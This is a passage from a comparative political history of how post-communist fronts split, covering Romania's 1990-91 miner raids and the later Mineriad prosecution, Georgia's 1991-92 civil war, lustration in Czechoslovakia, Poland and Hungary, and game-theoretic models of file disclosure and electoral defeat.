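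Human Rights Watch puts the number of miners at about 10,000. For the next 48 hours they attacked opposition groups, newspapers and party headquarters, as well as Roma communities and bystanders. The police often watched and sometimes helped. According to Radio Romania International's *The miner raids of June 1990*, intelligence service employees led the miners around the city, and the targets included the university and the offices of the National Liberals and the Christian Democratic National Peasant Party. The miners badly beat Marian Munteanu, who led the Students' League, and the authorities then jailed him for several weeks. *Protest and Freedom of Expression*, a paper in the Refworld database, cites evidence from Radio Free Europe that former officers of the Securitate, Ceaușescu's secret police, had organised the miners.

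Published casualty figures vary, partly because they cover different things. *Instanța supremă restituie definitiv dosarul Mineriadei la Parchet pentru refacerea rechizitoriului* (2026), a report by the Romanian state news agency Agerpres, summarises the prosecutors' latest indictment, which gives the highest official count of the injured. Radio Romania International's *The 1990 miners raids file back on prosecutors table* gives a higher death toll and blames the miners for it.

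| Account | Dead | Hurt | Detained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecutors, in Agerpres | 4 | More than 1,300, physically or mentally | More than 1,200 |
| European Court of Human Rights | 5 (four shot, one stabbed) | More than 1,000 victims in all | 263 in the first police raid |
| *Protest and Freedom of Expression*, citing Helsinki Watch | 6 | Hundreds | More than 1,000 |
| Radio Romania International | At least 6 | 700 | 1,000 |
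| Opposition newspapers | More than 100 | | |

The four people the prosecutors counted as killed are probably the four whom the security forces shot on 13 June. If so, they died before the first trainload of miners arrived, and soldiers and police committed the worst violence of the three days. All the official accounts give figures far below the opposition newspapers' figure.

People also dispute whether the government needed the miners. Radio Romania International points out that the army had already restored order when Iliescu made his appeal. The Court's chronology is more favourable to him, since the railway released the wagons on the evening of 13 June, while fighting continued. But soldiers had driven the crowd out of the television building by about 1 a.m., so there was little left to defend by the time Iliescu sent the miners to University Square. The Front had also decided to mobilise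 civilians on 11 June, before the riots. This is strong evidence against the claim that the leaders turned to workers only because the police had lost control of the city, though it does not prove that anyone planned the wrecking of party offices.

Romanian prosecutors allege that the June 1990 attack on the square was a pretext for going after opinion leaders, students, intellectuals and anyone else who might oppose the new government (Fodor, *Former Romanian president, PM to be prosecuted in 1990 miners' riot case*). If they are right, the attack was part of a purge in the full sense of the word, but no court has yet ruled on the evidence.

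It is less clear whether the victims were former allies. The National Liberals and the Peasant Party had never belonged to the Front, although they had shared the provisional council with it since February. Cornea and Blandiana had belonged to it, but they were not jailed. The students and the people wounded in December had fought the same dictator and believed that Iliescu's people had taken the revolution from them. Because the men in office called out the crowd, the treatment of these protesters reached steps 5 and 6 of the scale.

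The violence was also brief. The government did not ban the opposition parties, and they competed in the next election. Gabriel Andreescu, a human rights activist who was there, told Radio Romania International that the raids should have reduced the opposition to a marginal force, but failed because of how Bucharest's residents reacted. In a later report, Human Rights Watch described an "enormous international outcry" that badly damaged the government's reputation. The courts kept trying people arrested in the anti-government riots until the spring of 1991, and Human Rights Watch found irregularities in the process from the start.

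### The miners return, and the Front divides

Iliescu publicly thanked the miners before they went home in June 1990. By September 1991, Roman's government had lifted controls on many prices, and wages in the Jiu Valley had fallen behind. On 25 September, about 10,000 miners under their union leader, Miron Cozma, returned to Bucharest uninvited on trains they had seized. They wanted higher pay and the resignation of both Roman and Iliescu, and they attacked the government building.

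Roman's cabinet fell the next day. The miners then turned on parliament and the presidential palace. They left on 28 September with a promise of higher wages, after Iliescu negotiated with Cozma. Four people had died, almost as many as in June 1990, and 455 had been injured. Theodor Stolojan, an economist, became prime minister in October.

The march probably happened because the government had taught the miners in June 1990 how to take over the capital. It had supplied the trains, let them beat people in front of the police and punished none of them, so Cozma needed only to choose a new target. Some of Roman's supporters suspected that Iliescu had welcomed the march, since it removed his main rival in the Front and the two men had been quarrelling over the speed of economic reform. But the miners also demanded Iliescu's resignation and marched on his palace, so he is unlikely to have arranged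 it.

Roman lost office, which is step 2 on the six-step scale, as Vladimír Mečiar had in Slovakia five months earlier. The scale does not capture the fact that a committee of deputies dismissed Mečiar, while a crowd with petrol bombs forced Roman out.

The division of the party itself was quite orderly. In March 1992 Roman's supporters won control of the Front at its national convention. Iliescu's supporters walked out and founded the Democratic National Salvation Front. In the September elections, Iliescu's party came first with about 28 percent of the lower-house vote, while Roman's came third with 10 percent. Iliescu kept the presidency in a second round in October. Roman's party, which changed its name to the Democratic Party in 1993, went into opposition.

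Romania's Front divided twice, and it was the first division that brought violence. That division was between the people who controlled the state and those who left in January 1990, who had no deputies, local branches or share of the Front's voters. Both factions of 1992 came from inside the government, and by then each had all three.

In 1996 the Democratic Party joined a coalition with the National Liberals and the Peasant Party, whose offices the miners had wrecked when Roman was prime minister. Roman became president of the Senate and later foreign minister. Since 2020 he has belonged to the Social Democratic Party, which descends from the party Iliescu's supporters founded to oppose Roman.

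### The criminal case in 2026

More than 36 years later, no court has decided whether Romania's leaders committed a crime in June 1990. The European Court ruled in 2014 that Romania had failed to investigate that month's killings and beatings effectively. Romania's supreme court sentenced Cozma to 18 years in prison in 1999, but for the 1991 march, which had turned against the government.

Prosecutors first accused Iliescu in 2005, according to *Romania indicts ex-president again over 1990 crackdown*, a JusticeInfo article. They sent the case to court in 2017, but three years later the judges sent it back for the investigation to restart from scratch. Manolache and Zaharia (2025) reported in *Former president Ion Iliescu sent again to trial in the Mineriad file* that military prosecutors charged Iliescu, Roman and six others with crimes against humanity in the spring of 2025. "Mineriad" is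 the Romanian name for the miners' marches. The other defendants included the former deputy prime minister Gelu Voican Voiculescu, the former intelligence chief Virgil Măgureanu, and Cozma. Iliescu died in August 2025, aged 95.

In a final decision on 4 December 2026, the High Court ordered prosecutors to redraft the indictment. The judges upheld an April ruling that the indictment did not properly describe what each defendant had done or analyse the evidence. They excluded the evidence that prosecutors had gathered between June 2021 and April 2024 because the prosecutors had obtained it unfairly and unlawfully. They also excluded the defendants' statements to a parliamentary inquiry. *Romania's Supreme Court returns June 1990 Mineriad case to prosecutors* (Traicu, 2026) quotes the order. The prosecutors have five days from receiving the order to correct the indictment and tell the court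 whether they still want a trial or want to take the case back.

Agerpres does not list Roman as a defendant, though it names him among the leaders whom prosecutors hold responsible. Europa FM's *Dosarul Mineriadei din 1990, retrimis la Parchetul General* (2026) counts him among the accused. *Dosarul Mineriadei se întoarce din nou la Parchet* (Colgiu-David, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege the repression involved the interior ministry, the defence ministry and the intelligence service, as well as thousands of miners and workers. After the latest ruling, prosecutors will have to argue this case without much of the material they collected in the second investigation.

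### Georgia: a bloc with a private army on each side

Georgia was still a Soviet republic when it held its first multi-party election, on 28 October 1990. Round Table–Free Georgia, an alliance of nationalist parties led by Zviad Gamsakhurdia, won 54 percent of the vote and 155 of the 250 seats in parliament. Gamsakhurdia was a literary scholar whom the Soviet authorities had jailed in the 1970s for his human rights work. The communists won 64 seats and handed over power peacefully.

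The bloc had never united the whole opposition. Several other nationalist groups refused to take part in an election to what was still a Soviet institution, and had chosen a rival assembly, the National Congress, a few weeks before the vote. The Congress was allied with Jaba Ioseliani, a playwright and professor who had served 17 years for robbing a bank in Leningrad. In 1989 he had founded a militia called the Mkhedrioni, or Horsemen. Estimates of its size in 1991 range from 1,000 to 7,000 members. It took part in the war over South Ossetia and was notorious for extortion, robbery and illegal roadblocks.

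Gamsakhurdia jailed Ioseliani in February 1991 and banned his militia, the Mkhedrioni. This counts as imprisonment (step 5) on the scale, although the two men had been rivals for longer than they had been allies, and a government can hardly let a private army set up roadblocks. But the militia's fighters remained, and they now blamed the president and wanted their leader freed.

In December 1990, Georgia's parliament set up a National Guard to defend the government. Its commander, Tengiz Kitovani, was a sculptor and a deputy of the Round Table bloc who had been one of Gamsakhurdia's closest supporters. The Guard grew out of volunteers, and many of its men were more loyal to Kitovani than to any ministry.

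Gamsakhurdia seemed stronger than any leader in Warsaw or Prague. Georgians voted overwhelmingly for independence in March 1991, parliament declared it on 9 April, and on 26 May he won the presidency with about 87 percent of the vote. Critics accused him of controlling the press, making decisions alone and treating every opponent as an agent of Moscow.

The break came in August, after hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, on the 19th. Gamsakhurdia ordered the National Guard placed under the interior ministry and removed Kitovani from command. Gamsakhurdia's critics saw this as giving in to the plotters, and his defenders as an attempt to deny Soviet troops an excuse to attack. Kitovani refused and took a large part of the Guard to a camp outside Tbilisi. The prime minister, Tengiz Sigua, had resigned days before and joined the president's opponents.

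Neither Gamsakhurdia nor Kitovani could easily back down. If Gamsakhurdia had let Kitovani keep his troops after dismissing him, he would have had no control over them. Kitovani could see what had happened to Ioseliani, and he would have had little reason to trust any promise of safety from Gamsakhurdia once the Guard had disbanded. This was a clear case of the commitment problem. Kitovani's position depended entirely on his armed men, whereas Petr Kučera of Civic Forum could lose the leadership of the deputies and still have a seat, a salary and a party to join.

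On 2 September police fired on an opposition demonstration in Tbilisi and wounded several people. Later that month the government arrested Giorgi Chanturia, who led one of the parties behind the National Congress. Opponents of the president occupied the television station, protected by the Guard's rebels, and Gamsakhurdia declared a state of emergency. Clashes continued through the autumn, and by December the opposition parties, Sigua's followers, the rebel Guard and the remains of the Mkhedrioni were on the same side. They too were a negative coalition, with little in common except wanting Gamsakhurdia out.

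### The fighting in Tbilisi

The rebels attacked the parliament building on 22 December 1991. Gamsakhurdia held out in its bunker for two weeks with guardsmen who had stayed loyal. Each side had at most a few thousand men, but they used artillery and rockets on the main avenue of a crowded city and left much of the avenue in ruins. During the fighting the rebels freed Ioseliani from prison. On 2 January he and Kitovani set up a Military Council, declared the president deposed and brought back Sigua as prime minister. Gamsakhurdia fled the city on 6 January and eventually found refuge in Chechnya.

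At least 113 people died and around 700 were injured, and no front in this comparison divided more violently. The Merab Kostava Society, one of the parties that had run with Gamsakhurdia in 1990, fought alongside the rebels. So within fifteen months of the bloc's election victory, the head of its government, the commander of its army and one of its member parties had all helped to drive out its leader by force.

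The rebels had won a war but had no legal claim to govern. In March 1992 they invited Eduard Shevardnadze to lead the country. He was a former Soviet foreign minister who had run Georgia for the Communist Party in the 1970s and early 1980s. A State Council replaced the Military Council, and Kitovani became defence minister in May. Gamsakhurdia's supporters, known as Zviadists, kept control of parts of western Georgia. In August Kitovani's troops entered Abkhazia, and the war there ended in September 1993 with a heavy Georgian defeat.

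Gamsakhurdia had returned to western Georgia that month, and his forces took several towns. Shevardnadze had to ask Russia for help and agreed to bring Georgia into the Commonwealth of Independent States, the Russian-led association of former Soviet republics. With Russian support, his troops retook the railway town of Samtredia in October and Zugdidi, Gamsakhurdia's base, on 6 November. Gamsakhurdia died of a gunshot wound on 31 December 1993. Officials called it suicide, but some of his supporters have never believed that.

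The victors then fell out. Kitovani lost the defence ministry in 1993. In January 1995 police arrested him as he led an armed column towards Abkhazia, and a court later sentenced him to eight years in prison. After a car bomb injured Shevardnadze in August 1995, the government banned the Mkhedrioni and arrested Ioseliani, who received an 11-year sentence. Both men got out early. It is hard to say whether these sentences count as a purge, because both men had led private armies and the evidence against Ioseliani was disputed. The sentences ended the political careers of the two men who had brought Shevardnadze back, and from then on the state had no armed rival in the capital.

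### Two routes to violence

In both countries, a front won a competitive election with a large majority before the worst violence between its former members began. The election decided who was entitled to govern but left open who could bring armed men into the capital.

| | Romania | Georgia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front's first election victory | May 1990, two-thirds of the seats | October 1990, 155 of 250 seats |
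| Who used force | Police, soldiers, and workers and miners whom the government had called in; miners acting for themselves in 1991 | Rebel guardsmen and a militia against the elected president and his loyal troops |
| Deaths in the capital | 4 to 6 in most accounts of June 1990; 4 in September 1991 | At least 113 |
| What became of the losers | Opposition parties remained legal; Roman led a party and later held office again | Gamsakhurdia fled and died in 1993 |
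| First change of government through an election afterwards | 1996 | 2012 |

In Romania the government used civilian miners as well as its own forces. The miners could do things that would have been awkward for the police, such as wrecking a party's office, and the government could describe the result as popular anger. Using miners probably also kept the death toll down, since axes and sticks kill fewer people than artillery. But the government could not keep the miners away for good, and in 1991 the men who had come to save Roman's government the year before returned and brought it down.

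In Georgia the government had the opposite problem. Gamsakhurdia won every vote he faced but could not command his own Guard. Kitovani and Ioseliani each led an armed faction in the strict sense, with troops who followed him rather than the state. Each attempt to bring such a group under control gave it a reason to fight while it still could.

The Romanian leaders had much firmer control of the state from the start. Their army and police had survived the revolution and took orders from a single government, and after December 1989 no faction of the Front commanded its own regiment. This may be why Iliescu and Roman fought out their split only at a convention and in an election.

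### How far Georgia can be compared

Georgia had to build a state while its leaders were fighting over it. Poland and Czechoslovakia already had national armies, courts and ministries, while Georgia's institutions were Soviet and answered to Moscow. Georgia's new Guard was only about eight months old when it split. Unsurprisingly, volunteers with their own rifles filled the gap, a problem Polish politicians did not face.

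The war in South Ossetia began in January 1991, soon after the Georgian parliament abolished the region's autonomy. It gave the militias weapons and combat experience, let them justify their existence as patriotic, and made compromise look like treason. Hungarian and Bulgarian politicians accused one another of helping the communists, but neither country was at war.

The Soviet Union dissolved during the siege of the parliament building. Moscow had stopped governing Georgia, but its troops were still there with large stores of arms. Gamsakhurdia's supporters have long accused the local Soviet command of helping the rebels, and some weapons certainly passed from its bases to Georgian fighters through sale, theft or gift. Western governments had hardly begun to deal with Georgia, so neither side had much foreign support to lose.

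Because of these differences, we cannot tell how much of the violence came from the split between Gamsakhurdia and his allies and how much from the collapse around them. But the Soviet collapse alone cannot fully explain the violence. Lithuania also left the Soviet Union in 1991, after Soviet troops had killed civilians in its capital, and had to create an army. Its front, Sąjūdis, gave up power peacefully after losing the 1992 election to the former communists. Unlike Georgia, Lithuania had no war over territory and no commander with a private militia. Comparing the two countries therefore helps separate the effect of the end of Soviet rule from the effects of those two conditions, but not the effects of the two conditions from each other.

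Romania is closer than Georgia to the peaceful cases because it was an established state with a national army and fought no war over territory, but its old regime fell differently from theirs. The Front took power during armed fighting, in which it had to defend the television station, and without round-table talks or agreed rules. Its leaders had governed for six months when they called in the miners. Czechoslovakia's front was almost as new, but it had negotiated with a government that was still in place and had not faced armed fighting.

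## Secret police files and screening laws: exclusion without bloodshed

In the countries where the fronts divided peacefully, a politician could still ruin a former ally with a secret police file. The communist secret police had recruited informers inside the opposition, and the new governments inherited the records that survived. Lustration is the legal screening of officials and candidates for past work with the secret police or the communist party. Lustration is the best reason to doubt that these countries escaped purges, because dissidents as well as communists appeared in the files.

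### Czechoslovakia names ten deputies

The Czechoslovak parliament screened its own members first. A commission investigating the police attack on students on 17 November 1989 also compared the deputies' names with the registers of the StB, the communist secret police. According to *A witch-hunt in Prague* (Low and Annear 1991), an interview with one of the deputies on the registers, those deputies could either resign quietly or have the commission name them in parliament, with no right of appeal. Ten refused to resign, and the commission named them in March 1991.

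The deputy in the interview was Jan Kavan, who had spent 20 years in exile in Britain supporting the opposition at home. He had voted to give the commission its powers, and later said he had been naive. The registers listed him under the codename Kato from 1968 to June 1970. Kavan insisted he had never knowingly worked for the StB. By his account, the interior ministry then spent eight months ignoring court orders to hand over the papers he needed to prove it.

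Kavan compared the process to Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists in the United States. In *The Left Has Found a Martyr*, an article in the British weekly *The Spectator*, de Candole replied that "there has been no purge". All the parties in parliament, including the communists, had members on the commission, which convicted no one. Kavan faced no danger to his liberty, family or property. His colleagues had voted that he should give up his seat, but he kept it. De Candole also argued that former informers had to leave public office because whoever held their files could blackmail them.

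De Candole was right about how little the state could do to Kavan, but he trusted the registers too much. He repeated the commission's view that anybody listed as a collaborator must have known it. The federal Constitutional Court rejected that view in a November 1992 judgment, included in the Czech Constitutional Court's *Overview of the most important legal regulations* (1992). The court found that StB officers had opened some files without the person's knowledge, sometimes only to look busy. Kavan's name was in one of these doubtful categories. According to Times Higher Education's *Eyewitness*, he cleared his name in January 1996. He became foreign minister in Miloš Zeman's government in 1998.

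### The screening law of October 1991

That October, parliament extended screening to much of the public sector. For five years, the new law barred StB officers and registered collaborators from many posts in the civil service, the army, the state media, the universities and majority state-owned companies. The ban also covered Communist Party officials at district level or above, members of the party's militia, and people who had studied for more than three months at certain Soviet universities. Seats in parliament were exempt, so voters could still elect people who were barred from these posts.

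Klaus's Civic Democratic Party led the right-wing deputies who amended the government's bill, according to Green Left's *Velvet revolution shows an iron fist*. The ban could affect even Alexander Dubček, the leader of the Prague Spring. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that applicants had to prove their innocence with an affidavit or an interior ministry certificate, and that people already in senior posts had 30 days to produce one.

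Dubček claimed that the law took basic rights away from about a million people. The Constitutional Court's figures were far lower. By 7 September 1992 the interior ministry had issued 168,928 certificates, and 15,424 of them, or 9 percent, showed an StB record. Without the doubtful categories the number fell to 11,363, about 0.16 percent of everyone in work. These figures do not measure how many people lost a job, because some of those with a record neither held nor wanted a restricted post. But the certificates covered only links to the StB, so the count probably misses people whom the law barred for their rank in the party or service in the militia.

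Ninety-nine federal deputies had challenged the law in March 1992. On 26 November the court struck down the doubtful categories, along with the interior ministry commission that heard appeals in such cases. The commission had settled only about 300 appeals and found conscious collaboration in just 13. The court also removed the defence and interior ministers' right to grant exemptions, but upheld the rest of the law.

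The judges argued mainly that the old secret police had planned to survive the revolution. On 28 November 1989, eleven days after the police attack, a directive ordered StB officers to place agents in the new political movements and set the movements' leaders against one another. In early December, a deputy interior minister ordered his staff to discard compromising files. The department that dealt with "internal enemies" had 20,337 volumes in October 1989 and 2,189 by the end of January 1990. The judges held that a democratic state could protect itself by setting conditions for future employment in sensitive posts.

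Because the files had been destroyed, the state had reason to worry about hidden agents, but the surviving records were a poor basis for identifying them. At least 117 former secret policemen received false clearances in 1991 and 1992, according to Times Higher Education, while Kavan waited almost five years to clear his name. The court had also defended the law as temporary, due to expire at the end of 1996. Slovakia let it lapse, but the Czech parliament extended it, eventually without a time limit.

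### Poland: a list of 66 names

Poland had no screening law when its parliament opened the files. Jan Olszewski, a lawyer who had defended dissidents, led a minority government of right-wing parties with roots in Solidarity. On 28 May 1992 the Sejm ordered his interior minister, Antoni Macierewicz, to disclose which senior officials had collaborated with the communist secret police. A week later Macierewicz gave parliament a secret list. According to Szczerbiak's *Post-communist truth-revelation procedures as a means of political legitimation and de-legitimation* (2017), it named 66 leading politicians and officials allegedly recorded in the archives as informers. President Lech Wałęsa was among them.

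The list leaked to the press at once. Shortly after midnight on 5 June, the Sejm voted the government out. Olszewski had proposed an independent commission to check the names, but the deputies did not debate the idea. He hinted that forces linked to the old regime had conspired against him, and many on the Polish right still see that night as a coup.

Newman, Mapes and Mitraszewska (1992), in *Hunt for Reds Clouds Polish Politics As New Prime Minister Urges Coalition*, reported that horror at a coming inquisition had shocked parliament into acting. This explains why parliament acted so quickly better than it explains why the government fell. The government had no majority and would probably have fallen anyway. Wałęsa withdrew his support on 26 May, two days before the Sejm asked for the names, and opposition deputies filed their motion of no confidence on 29 May. But Wałęsa was on the list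 and pressed the Sejm to vote quickly, so it is easy to see why Olszewski's supporters suspected a cover-up.

The list also hurt the side that produced it. Macierewicz was deputy chairman of the Christian National Union, one of the governing parties, and the list named the party's chairman, Wiesław Chrzanowski. The Independent reported that the party later expelled Macierewicz for releasing the files. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled the Sejm's order unconstitutional.

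Macierewicz's list was probably right about Wałęsa. When he ran for president again in 2000, a screening court accepted his statement that he had never collaborated. But in 2016 the widow of General Czesław Kiszczak, the communist interior minister, tried to sell a file he had kept at home. It contained an agreement to inform, dated 21 December 1970 and signed with Wałęsa's name and the codename "Bolek", as well as reports on fellow shipyard workers and receipts for payments. Wałęsa denies informing, and the secret police did forge documents about him. Szczerbiak nevertheless thinks the file persuaded most Poles, though they still took a broadly positive view of what Wałęsa had done for the country. Parliament had none of this evidence in June 1992. A name on the list meant only that the archives contained some record of that person, and the deputies had no way to tell an active informer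 from someone the police had tried and failed to recruit.

Allegations unsupported by any file could also do damage. Politicians who had fallen out with Wałęsa repeatedly called his closest aide, Mieczysław Wachowski, a communist agent. The Independent described a 1975 photograph of five men dressed for football. Jarosław Kaczyński, whom Wachowski had displaced at Wałęsa's side, said the men were secret policemen and identified one as Wachowski. A police officer in Lublin then came forward and said he was the man Kaczyński had identified.

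### Instruction 0015/92

In October 1992, under the government that replaced Olszewski's, the State Protection Office issued internal instruction 0015/92. It allowed officers of Poland's new security service to watch parties that opposed Wałęsa or the prime minister, Hanna Suchocka. A team under Colonel Jan Lesiak, which included former communist secret policemen, allegedly also tried to break up right-wing parties that wanted screening. Kaczyński made the instruction public at a press conference in 1993.

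Kaczyński's later party, Law and Justice, blamed this operation for the collapse of several parties in the 1993 election, including his own Centre Agreement. An article on the website of Polart Center, a shop selling Polish goods, says that files found in Lesiak's cabinet made the charge more credible. It is easier to believe that the surveillance took place than that it decided the election, because the new 5 percent threshold would have kept several of the divided right-wing parties out of parliament even without it.

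If the allegations are true, they are the most serious in this section. Under screening laws, people at least learned what the state held against them, and most of them could appeal to a court. Kaczyński and his colleagues could not appeal against an operation they did not know about, and the people who ordered it served a president Kaczyński had helped elect.

### Milder laws in Poland and Hungary

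Poland finally passed a screening law in April 1997. It required about 20,000 officials to state whether they had worked for the communist security services. Officials who admitted it could keep their posts, but a false statement brought a ten-year ban from public office. *To what extent is lustration an effective mechanism* (Zieba, 2023) groups this law with Hungary's and Romania's as laws that gave people a second chance, and contrasts them with Czechoslovakia's, which dismissed people. A government led by Kaczyński later tried to extend the declarations to some 700,000 people, including journalists and academics, but the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the main provisions in May 2007.

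Hungary's 1994 law was milder still. Panels of judges checked senior officials, and those with a compromising past could resign quietly or stay and let the judges publish the finding. Gyula Horn, the Socialist prime minister, stayed. The judges reported that he had served in a militia that helped crush the 1956 revolution, which voters already knew, and he remained in office until he lost the 1998 election. Czechoslovak deputies had faced almost the same choice in March 1991, but the Hungarian judges reached their findings before anyone announced a name. Bulgaria also acted late, and Pettai and Pettai, in *Transitional Justice and Memory*, describe its efforts as halting.

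### Why a front might keep the files closed

The delay in Poland and Hungary is puzzling because their oppositions had suffered from informers and had won elections by 1990. The political scientist Monika Nalepa explains it using a problem described by the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper who has lost interest in the crime wants to free his victim but fears that she will identify him to the police. She promises to keep quiet, but he cannot believe her, because once she is free she has no reason to keep her word. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper evidence of something terrible she has done. He can then release her safely, because he can expose her if she talks.

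In 1989 the communists faced the same commitment problem as the kidnapper. If they gave up power, the new government might prosecute or dismiss them, whatever it had promised at the round table. *Infiltration as insurance* (Nalepa 2007) argues that the secret police files solved this problem. The communists knew which dissidents had informed, but the opposition did not. The files served as insurance only if the opposition suspected that it had informers in its ranks without knowing how many, and the communists could expose them if it broke its promise.

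Suppose, using invented numbers, that a front would gain 10 from a screening law, because its voters want one, but lose 30 if an informer among its leaders were exposed. If the front puts the chance of exposure at one in two, it can expect a result of 10 − (0.5 × 30) = −5 from opening the files, so it keeps them closed and the communists can safely step down. If it puts the chance at one in ten, it can expect 10 − (0.1 × 30) = 7, so it will open the files, and communists who foresee this have reason to hold on to power. The front gains from opening the files only if it puts the chance below one in three. Because the decision depends only on the front's suspicions, even a front with no informers may keep the files closed and so protect its old enemies.

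Nalepa tested the argument in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. *Captured Commitments* (Nalepa 2010) uses case studies to show when communists would step down despite the risk of punishment. She interviewed members of the political elite for *Hostages and Skeletons in Poland, Hungary, and the Czech Republic* (Nalepa 2010), a chapter of her book on the subject. The interviews supported the model's assumption that accountability for past abuses was an important issue during the round table talks. They are weaker evidence that fear of exposure kept the files closed, since a politician who had protected informers would be reluctant to say so. The book therefore also draws on archives and survey experiments.

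The model treats the opposition as a single player, which is a problem when former allies are competing. Suppose the front in the example has split, and one faction consists mostly of people who were never dissidents. It thinks there is a one in ten chance that the files will expose one of its own leaders and a one in two chance that they will expose a rival, whose disgrace would be worth 10 to it. Opening the files is now worth 10 − 3 + 5 = 12. This closely resembles Czechoslovakia in 1991, where many of Klaus's activists had lived ordinary lives under communism while his rivals had spent years as targets of the StB. When a front splits, the communists can therefore lose the insurance that helped persuade them to negotiate.

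Macierewicz's conduct is harder to explain, because he was a prominent former dissident and the files exposed his own party's chairman. The Sejm had ordered him to disclose the names, but he obeyed with enthusiasm. He may have cared more about the truth, or about bringing down Wałęsa, than about the harm the list would do to his side.

### The uses of suspicion

*How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?* (Nalepa and Sonin, 2020) explains why a politician with no secrets may keep the secret police files closed, even though opening them could ruin rivals who have some. The model has an incumbent whose past holds no surprises, such as a known former communist, and a challenger from the old opposition who may have been an informer. Any compromising material on the challenger is held by a former secret policeman with extreme political views. If a compromised challenger wins, the policeman can force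 him to adopt extreme policies by threatening to publish the material. Voters foresee this and become wary of the challenger.

Suppose that the incumbent's policies are 6 steps away from what the typical voter wants. The challenger has an 80 percent chance of being a moderate, 4 steps away in the other direction, and a 20 percent chance of being an extremist, 10 steps away. If the incumbent opens the files, voters know that any challenger still in the race is clean. They expect his policies to be an average of (0.8 × 4) + (0.2 × 10) = 5.2 steps away, which is closer than the incumbent's, so the incumbent loses. If the files stay closed, suppose voters think there is an even chance that the challenger is compromised. They then expect half the moderates to govern as extremists, so the average distance rises to (0.4 × 4) + (0.6 × 10) = 7.6 steps, and the incumbent wins. With these numbers, the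 incumbent can win by keeping the files closed whenever voters think the chance of a compromised challenger is above one in six.

Nalepa and Sonin found less disclosure than usual in post-communist Europe when conditions matched their model, but they had only 14 electoral terms to compare. The model suggests that closed files may not protect any of the former allies, because every former dissident remains under suspicion and the innocent cannot clear themselves.

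Ang and Nalepa, in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?*, argue that screening helps voters by making such blackmail impossible. Their example is Wałęsa, who was president for five years while Kiszczak had the file in his house. Kiszczak could have threatened him with it, but there is no proof that he did. Gonzalez-Ocantos (2024), reviewing Nalepa's later work in *The Knowns and Unknowns of Repression under Authoritarianism*, points out that blackmail is hard to observe and asks why a blackmailer would demand a change of policy when he could ask for money or favours.

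### A substitute for revenge, or a weapon?

| Episode | What it did to former allies | Step on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming of Czechoslovak deputies, March 1991 | Exposed ten who refused to resign; they remained free | 4 (harassment), or 2 (loss of office) for any who resigned quietly |
| Czechoslovak screening law, October 1991 | Barred those on the registers from many public posts | 3 (legal exclusion) |
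| Macierewicz's list, June 1992 | Exposed Wałęsa and others without a hearing | 4 |
| Fall of Olszewski's government, June 1992 | Removed ministers by a vote in parliament | 2 |
| Instruction 0015/92, October 1992 | Put opposition parties under surveillance, and allegedly tried to split them | 4 |
| Hungarian law, 1994 | Threatened officials with publicity unless they resigned | 2 at most |
| Polish law, 1997 | Barred those who lied about their past | 3 |

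No one was imprisoned or killed in these episodes, so none was a violent purge. The five-year ban from certain posts was also mild compared with what the communists had done, as those who see screening as a lawful substitute for revenge can point out. The Constitutional Court recalled that in 1951 the Czechoslovak communists had moved 77,500 people from office jobs to production work, and that in 1958 a secret resolution had barred whole classes of people, and their close relatives, from important jobs.

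Screening probably wasn't what kept the peace. Poland had no screening law until 1997 and Hungary had none until 1994, yet former opposition allies in both countries did not jail or kill one another either. A law may have satisfied some Czech activists who had demanded a purge in 1990, but nobody can show that they would have turned to violence without it.

The evidence that politicians used the files as a weapon is stronger. Klaus's party helped write a law that threatened its rivals more than itself, Macierewicz released names that nobody had checked, and Kaczyński accused Wachowski based on a football photograph. But the effects were hard to control. The Czechoslovak law mainly targeted people who had served the old regime, and Macierewicz lost his ministry and his place in his party.

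We cannot easily use public opinion to judge whether the screening laws were fair, because a harsh law may partly create the attitudes that seem to justify it. In *Transitional Justice and Changing Memories of the Past in Central Europe*, David (2013) asked people in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland to judge short descriptions of wrongdoing under communism. Their answers reflected the screening law their country had adopted.

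Prominent people often recovered from these attacks. Kavan became foreign minister, Kaczyński became prime minister, and Macierewicz became defence minister in 2015. Ordinary people on the registers had fewer ways to defend themselves. In March 2003 the Czech interior ministry put the names of 75,000 collaborators on its website, and the police offered a printed version in 12 volumes (Mail & Guardian, *Czechs spies unmasked on internet*, 2003). A deputy minister said that publishing the names should not harm the people listed too much.

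## Elections: why the losing faction accepted defeat

Most of the politicians who lost office in these countries, whether because of a vote, a rival or a secret police file, prepared for the next election. Adam Przeworski, a Polish-born political scientist, gave the best-known explanation of such behaviour in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), a book about reform in eastern Europe and Latin America. He argued that losers obey the result when they value the chance of winning later more than fighting now. They don't have to love democracy, as long as they believe that the defeat is temporary and that they can compete again.

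Losing factions can't be assumed to accept electoral defeat. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, drew on about 3,000 elections since 1788 and found that, as of 2008, 68 countries had never seen one party peacefully hand over power to another after an election. On average, it took nine elections to produce the first change of government, but only 3.4 more to produce the second and 2.3 more to produce the third. Przeworski thinks the first change is so hard because nobody yet knows what the winners will do to the losers. When he told a Polish communist reformer that the party would lose a competitive election, the man replied that the important question was "what we would lose".

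It helped the factions of 1990 that they had just seen how the communists were treated after losing power. In Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia the old ruling parties could still run for parliament, and General Jaruzelski left the Polish presidency a free man. Mazowiecki's supporters could reasonably expect Wałęsa to treat them at least as well. Romanians had less reason for such confidence, because soldiers had shot Nicolae Ceaușescu after he fell from power.

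### A coin toss, repeated

Przeworski's simplest version of the argument, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), does without voters. A coin, possibly a biased one, decides who governs. The winner takes a share x of a prize worth 1, where x is more than half, and the loser gets the rest. When the term ends, they toss again. Both sides keep to this arrangement if it is worth more to each of them than a fight:

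Loser: (1 − x) + V_L > R_L

Winner: x + V_W > R_W

V is the present value of what a side expects from all later rounds, and R is what it expects from fighting. If the loser wins each later toss with the same probability p, then V_L = δ[px + (1 − p)(1 − x)] / (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, or today's value of a prize of 1 that arrives one round from now.

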